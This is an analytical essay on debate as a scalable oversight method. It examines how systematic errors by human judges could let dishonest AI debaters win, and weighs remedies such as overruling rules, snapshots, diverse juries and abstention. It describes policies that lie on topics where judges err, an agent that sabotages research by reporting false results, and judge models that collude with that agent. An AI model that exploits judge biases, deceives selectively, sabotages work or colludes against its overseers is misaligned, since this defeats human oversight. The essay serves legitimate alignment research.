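In a recursive debate, a person may answer only one leaf question from a tree of nearly a million, and the players decide which one. Even if people get only one question in a hundred wrong, those errors can matter, because a liar gains by ending the debate on a question that people answer wrongly in the liar's favour. Each split gives the liar another chance to steer towards such a question.

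Suppose Alice claims that most people who test positive for a certain disease have it. One person in 1,000 has the disease. The test detects 99% of cases, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, so only about 2% of those who test positive have the disease. If the debate stops at the leaf question of whether someone with a positive result probably has the disease, many people say yes and Alice wins. Bob could win by splitting the question once more, so that the judge only has to compare two numbers, which most people can do. Out of 100,000 people, 99 would test positive and have the disease, while 4,995 would test positive without having it.

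This is a systematic error, so asking ten people instead of one won't help much. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk.

### Which questions the error rate covers

Debate theory represents the human judge as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a procedure can consult but not inspect. In symbols,

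*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*.

The oracle *H* takes a question from the set *X* and returns an answer from *Y*. The answer is random because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. The procedure *M* consults *H*, and is like a debate with every branch written out and every leaf question put to people. *M* is too large to run in practice, so a real debate is a short cut to the answer *M* would give.

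*M*(*H*), the procedure run on people's actual answers, must be safe despite their errors. Repeating a question corrects for random errors. To get round a systematic error, *M* would have to reach its conclusion through different questions, but it has no way to identify the ones to avoid. It also can't trace an error to its cause. Li and colleagues point out that classical proof systems become much stronger when the protocol can inspect the inside of the black box it consults. For a human judge, this would mean something like reading the code of her judgement, which they consider implausible.

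A theorist can ask for less than a flawless *H* by assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ:

Pr*ₓ*₌μ[*H* is wrong on *x*] ≤ ε, where *x* is a question drawn from μ.

The assumption doesn't require anyone to know where the errors are, but it means little until someone specifies μ. It could be the *natural distribution*, the mix of questions people normally meet, or the *induced distribution*, the mix that trained players actually put to them.

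People's error rate in debates can be very different from their error rate on ordinary questions. Suppose people reliably err on 1% of ordinary questions, and the players steer 40% of leaf questions into that 1%. The error rate in the debates is then at least 40%, since people may also slip on the other questions. Yet they would still score 99% on a test of ordinary questions. In general, if players can make no question more than *C* times as common as it normally is, the error rate is at most *C*ε, where ε is the error rate on ordinary questions. In the example, *C* has to be at least 40. A protocol that held *C* to 5 would keep the error rate at or below 5%.

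Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording every leaf question that trained players produce. The natural distribution is harder to define, since there is no obvious ordinary mix of questions about machine-learning experiments. However, the induced distribution changes during training, so an error rate measured after 1,000 steps may be wrong after 5,000. Players can change it without a theory of human psychology. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, players trained only on an AI judge's verdicts learned to fool it.

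Psychologists already know some of the human errors that players might end up exploiting. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists three. Context effects change people's preference between two options when someone adds an irrelevant third. Anchoring pulls a numerical estimate towards a number the person has just seen. Satisficing means people stop searching once they have an acceptable answer. A debater who writes the leaf question can word it to exploit any of these, for example by mentioning a high figure before asking for an estimate.

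In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues name five weak points in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their own expertise. Small questions help with limited attention and partly with limited expertise, but they do less for the other three. Answering a short question can still require working out what would have happened if an experiment had used a different sample. Taking a question out of its context may even make a biased answer more likely. Where people's values conflict, it isn't clear what ε would measure, because there may be no agreed answer to compare *H*'s answer with.

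### When lying pays

A high error rate on leaf questions does not by itself make lying the better strategy. If a debater who always lies wins the 40% of debates in which it reaches a misleading question and loses the rest, *W*(*s*, *h*) is 0.4. Honest play would score ½, so training still favours honesty.

But a policy doesn't have to lie every time. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of topics on which a lie beats honest play with probability *w*, and answers honestly on all the others. Then

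*W*(*s*, *h*) = ½ + *a*(*w* − ½).

This is greater than ½ whenever *w* is, however small *a* is. If the policy lies on 2% of topics and wins 90% of those debates, it wins 50.8% overall. That advantage would be hard to notice in a graph of win rates, but the honest equilibrium no longer exists, and thousands of training steps can make lying a habit.

The same average error rate can therefore have opposite effects. If every lie has a 40% chance of reaching a misleading question, honesty wins. If lies always succeed on 40% of topics and always fail on the rest, a policy that can tell the topics apart wins 70% of its debates against an honest opponent. Researchers would miss this difference if they reported only the judge's average accuracy, so they would have to look at each kind of question separately, including rare ones.

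A dishonest debater can't exploit random human errors the way it can exploit shared ones. If the person picks the wrong side on 10% of all leaf questions, regardless of content, honest debaters still win nine times out of ten.

### A perfect reasoner with limited patience

A judge who makes no mistakes can still fail to reach the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) treats debate as a game and calls it *truth-promoting* if optimal play always ends with the right answer. In the simplest version of the game, a long list of facts describes the world, and a debater reveals one fact on each turn. The judge knows how likely every possible world is, updates correctly on each fact, and will hear *N* facts from each side.

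If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. This guarantee disappears if the judge allows each debater fewer turns than there are relevant facts. Suppose the question is whether an even number of four switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Each debater has three turns. The debater with the right answer reveals three switches, and the other spends three turns on unrelated facts. The fourth switch remains unknown, so the judge ends at exactly 50%. The best answer a debater can give this judge is therefore "50%", which is as far from the truth as from its opposite. With one more turn each, the debater with the right answer could have revealed the fourth switch and settled the question.

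In this example, an honest debater loses to stalling even though the debater tells only truths and the judge is perfectly rational. This is a reason to let debates run longer, or to split the question so that the judge never needs all four switches at once.

Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out lies about facts. They reason that lying is a bad move if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. That holds as long as the judge's test gives the right result. On a question that people reliably get wrong, the test confirms the lie, and the judge punishes the honest debater who objected. Kovařík and Carey also mention debates so biased that an honest debater could never convince the judge, however many arguments the rules allowed.

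### Letting the opponent overrule the person

If the opponent knows people are wrong about a question, the rules could let it use that knowledge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting debaters block questions on which they think people are likely to be biased. A more precise version of this idea applies to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it.

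1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some leaf questions as unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes.

If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, Bob can correct exactly those answers, so Alice can't win with a lie that depends on a human error. But Bob is trying to win, so he will also overrule correct answers to defeat true claims. When both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every set of changes Bob could make.

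Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice supports her claim with nine pieces of evidence, of which a majority must hold. Each piece leads to a different kind of leaf question, and each kind makes up 0.3% of μ. Bob can mark three kinds, 0.9% of μ in total. Six pieces of evidence remain, so Alice wins. If ε were 1.5%, Bob could mark five kinds and Alice would lose. If all nine pieces led to the same kind of question, he could defeat her by marking only that kind, 0.3% of μ.

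The protection thus depends on evidence that doesn't all fail together. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, raises a related difficulty for prover-estimator debate. One way to make an argument stable in that protocol is to take a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. The post argues that Alice could offer evidence that passes any check for independence a judge could run but is correlated enough to remove the vote's margin of safety. Its author doesn't work on debate and says no specialist has checked the argument. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't verify independence by asking people questions, and they list this as an open problem.

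### Using a snapshot to fix Bob's choices

Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so he can't write it out as a move in the debate. Cross-examination already gets around this by saving a copy of the player.

1. Bob receives the question for debate, and the software saves a copy of him at that moment. Call the copy Cliff.
2. To find out whether the rule marks a leaf question, the software asks Cliff. It resets him after each answer, so he can't adjust later answers to earlier ones.
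3. The software also asks Cliff about questions sampled from μ, to check that he doesn't mark too many.
4. Alice and Bob then debate. Bob may rewrite the person's answer only where Cliff marks the question.

Checking Cliff takes no human time. In a sample of 1,000 questions, a Cliff who marks 1% of μ would mark about 10, and one who marks 2% would mark about 20. Alice and Bob both develop from the same state as Cliff, so they can anticipate what he will mark, and Alice can plan an argument that avoids it.

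Without the snapshot, Bob could wait for an inconvenient answer and then declare the question unreliable. With it, he has to settle his choices in advance. This is also the snapshot's main weakness, because Cliff may have to know which questions people get wrong in parts of the argument that nobody has yet developed. A natural improvement would be to build up the rule as the debate moves down the tree, but the same or overlapping questions may come up in different branches, so the designers can't simply give each branch its own share of ε.

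Limits on computing power weaken the guarantee further, because Bob can then use only rules he can express compactly. For example, he might mark every question about conditional probability, but he couldn't mark a thousand unrelated errors.

### Two objections to the overruling rule

The first objection is that ε, the rate at which people are wrong, is hard to measure because many of the questions in these debates have no answer key.

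One partial reply from defenders of the approach is that developers can check the judges if they know μ. They can sample questions from μ, give them to a larger team with more expertise and time, and count how often the ordinary judges disagree with that team. If 300 sampled questions revealed no errors, the error rate on that mix of questions would be below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the team was right. The check finds errors that more expertise and time would correct, but not errors that the team shares with the judges.

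The other reply is to set ε according to how much it hinders useful work. Developers could raise it until the system stops making useful progress on, say, AI safety research, then lower it slightly. Proponents admit that this isn't a great option. It sets ε near the highest value the task allows, which may give more or less protection than people's errors require. If useful work becomes impossible above ε = 0.5% while people are wrong on 2% of questions, the chosen value will leave most of those errors uncorrected.

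The second objection is that a small fraction of all questions may include everything relevant to one debate. If the subject is a rarely studied enzyme, questions about it make up far less than 1% of the questions people normally meet. Bob can mark them all, and Alice loses even if every human answer is correct. He can do this because he chooses the rule after seeing the subject. Making him choose before he sees it would prevent this, but he would then have to know where people err on every subject.

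Measuring ε against the induced distribution makes it harder for Bob to cover a whole debate. But ε must then be at least as large as people's error rate on the questions the players bring. In the 40% example, Bob could overrule 40% of all leaf answers, and few arguments would survive. Developers must choose between a natural distribution, under which specialised truths may be impossible to defend, and an induced one, under which a safe ε may be too large to be useful. The rule works best for claims that people can support with evidence from many unrelated kinds of question.

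### What a safety case assumes about people

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. They make four main claims: debate training reaches something close to an equilibrium, the agent is mostly honest at that equilibrium, continued training keeps it honest while it is in use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

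Human judgement enters through the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. To limit these, they need people's answers not to depart too far from reality, and the model that simulates people during training not to depart too far from people's answers. These limits correspond to the two parts of a learned judge's error, *h* − *t* and *m* − *h*.

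To support the claim about people, they suggest trial debates in mathematics, where researchers could compare verdicts with known answers. They list three ways this evidence could fall short: nobody knows how low systematic error has to be, good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to questions without an answer key, and a check for known biases will miss unknown ones. For the claim about simulation, they mainly fear that a judge model could deliberately misrepresent people's judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Tests might show that today's judge models cannot do this, but whether tests could show the same for much more capable models is an open question.

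The setting demands less of the human judges because it excludes questions about values and confines the agent to AI research, where moral and emotional biases are probably less common, though reasoning failures are not. Buhl and colleagues also assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, and they try to ensure that sabotage would require many bad actions. Before anyone uses one of the agent's research papers, a second version of the model must defend the paper's accuracy in several debates and win all of them.

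Repeating the debate guards against random errors but does little about errors that human judges share. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of approval in each debate, it will pass ten debates in a row about once in ten billion attempts. But if 1% of the false papers the agent can write contain a flaw that people reliably overlook, at least 1% will pass however many debates are held. An agent in training would also learn to write more papers of that kind.

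Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer errors where the consequences are more severe, so the remaining errors would be minor. This seems reasonable for accidental mistakes but is less reassuring against an agent that looks for the exceptions, which is why their worst-case assumption is useful. They say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they expect reliable human input to be one of its hardest parts.

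### What a jury can add

A natural response to unreliable judges is to use more of them. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem describes when this works. If judges err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows when each judge is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time.

| Independent judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
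|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If all the judges share their errors, a jury of 101 is right exactly as often as one of them.

Real juries fall between these cases, because only some questions mislead most people. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on ordinary questions and 25% of the time on misleading ones, and the judges' errors are independent within each kind of question.

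| Share of misleading questions | One judge | Seven judges | Very large jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 93% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

In the second row, each judge is right 60% of the time on average, as in the earlier table, but even an enormous jury is right at most 70% of the time. In the last row, the players have brought more misleading questions, and the jury is worse than a single judge. Someone who ran an experiment on the natural distribution of questions would choose a large jury, and training could then shift the questions toward those where a large jury does worse than a single judge.

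Correlation also reduces how much each extra judge is worth. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, a blog post about organisations, describes a firm of 30 employees who might as well be "three, rehired ten times". For numerical ratings, this can be made precise. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation *r*, the average of *n* ratings is as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

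independent judges. With *r* = 0.31, 30 judges are worth three, and no number of further judges would bring the total above 3.2.

A better method of combining votes doesn't solve this problem. *RoPoLL* combines the scores of a jury of AI judges in a way that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury, whereas a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average without limit. This helps when a few judges are faulty. But a systematic error affects most of the jury in the same way, so any such method would treat the judges who are right as the faulty ones.

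### Diversity

Judges who make different mistakes leave the players fewer questions to exploit. Suppose people from each of three backgrounds are reliably wrong on 1% of questions, and the three sets of errors are unrelated. If one judge from each background votes, the majority is wrong only where at least two sets overlap, on about 0.03% of questions. If the sets are identical, the majority is still wrong on 1%.

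This is a stronger reason for diversity than the gain in average accuracy, which is only about one percentage point here. A dishonest player now has to steer the debate into a region about a thirtieth as large. Alice can also defend far more true claims under the overruling rule if ε can be 0.03% instead of 1%, because Bob can then no longer mark even one of the nine kinds of question that supported her claim.

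The calculation assumes that judges' errors are unrelated, which is the favourable case. People of very different backgrounds make many of the best-known errors, including the one about positive tests. The players also have an incentive to look for errors that the judges still share. Recruiting judges of different ages or nationalities may do little unless those differences affect which errors they make on the players' questions. Carro and colleagues' AI panels benefited from discussion only when their members differed, but this doesn't show which human differences matter.

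Diversity can reduce accuracy if it means accepting weaker judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time but share all their errors, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. With three independent judges who are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time. If the independent judges are each right only 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, below the 70% for judges who share their errors.

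A jury of seven also multiplies the human work. A training run of 32,000 debates at 11 minutes each would take the judges about 41,000 hours in total. In practice, a model would simulate the jury. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by letting the human judgement that their model simulates be an average or sample across several people. But if one model simulates all seven judges, they all share its errors, and the players will encounter those errors far more often than they encounter human judges.

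### Choosing and training the judges

Developers could instead look for people who make fewer systematic errors. A test of statistical reasoning would exclude most of those who misjudge the positive result. But researchers can test judges only on questions they can mark, and choosing the highest scorers may make the panel less diverse, leaving people with similar education and the same remaining blind spots.

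Another possibility is to choose judges who have no firm opinion on the subject. In Carro and colleagues' debates, judges who began with lower confidence improved by about four points more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers would also have to find new judges for each subject.

Training can deal with an error once someone has identified it. Developers might collect the leaf questions on which trained players win most often, have specialists find the misleading ones, and teach judges to recognise them. It is often easier to change the question than to retrain the judge. For example, a rule that debaters must express probabilities as counts of people would have exposed Alice's claim about the disease. Such remedies are slow, because a specialist must first discover each error and judges may then need weeks of practice. The players can move to another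 error within a few hundred updates. Banning a kind of question may also deprive honest debaters of one they needed.

Giving judges more time has limited promise. AISI wants researchers to study whether raters can learn how long to spend on each choice, and notes that the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard. A person who doesn't see that her first answer is wrong may also spend the extra time justifying it.

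### Letting the judge abstain

A judge who may decline to answer doesn't have to reward anyone when she is unsure. Kovařík and Carey mention the option of ignoring suspicious or uninformative debates. Confidence ratings from Carro and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this could help. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 would raise accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts would remain.

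The discarded verdicts must have been right about 56% of the time, so they contained little information. Even so, developers would need about 3,600 debates to obtain 1,000 verdicts above the cut-off, and one in four of those verdicts would still be wrong.

AISI suggests a milder version in which unsure answers, or answers from people who judge their own accuracy badly, count for less. This wastes fewer verdicts. But if verdicts are weighted by confidence, two correct judges who each report a confidence of 40 will lose to one incorrect judge who reports 90.

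Abstention also changes what the players try to do. If the reward is split when the judge abstains, the losing player gains by confusing her, because half the reward is better than none. If Alice loses whenever the judge abstains, Bob gains by confusing her, and true claims become harder to establish. Discarding the debate rewards no one for confusing the judge, but the policy then gets no training on the questions people find most difficult, which it may later face in use.

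A debater who expects a doubtful judge to abstain has a further reason to make her feel certain. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy made judges much more confident but no more accurate. Someone who misjudges the positive test result may not realize that the question is difficult, and if so, she will answer confidently rather than abstain.
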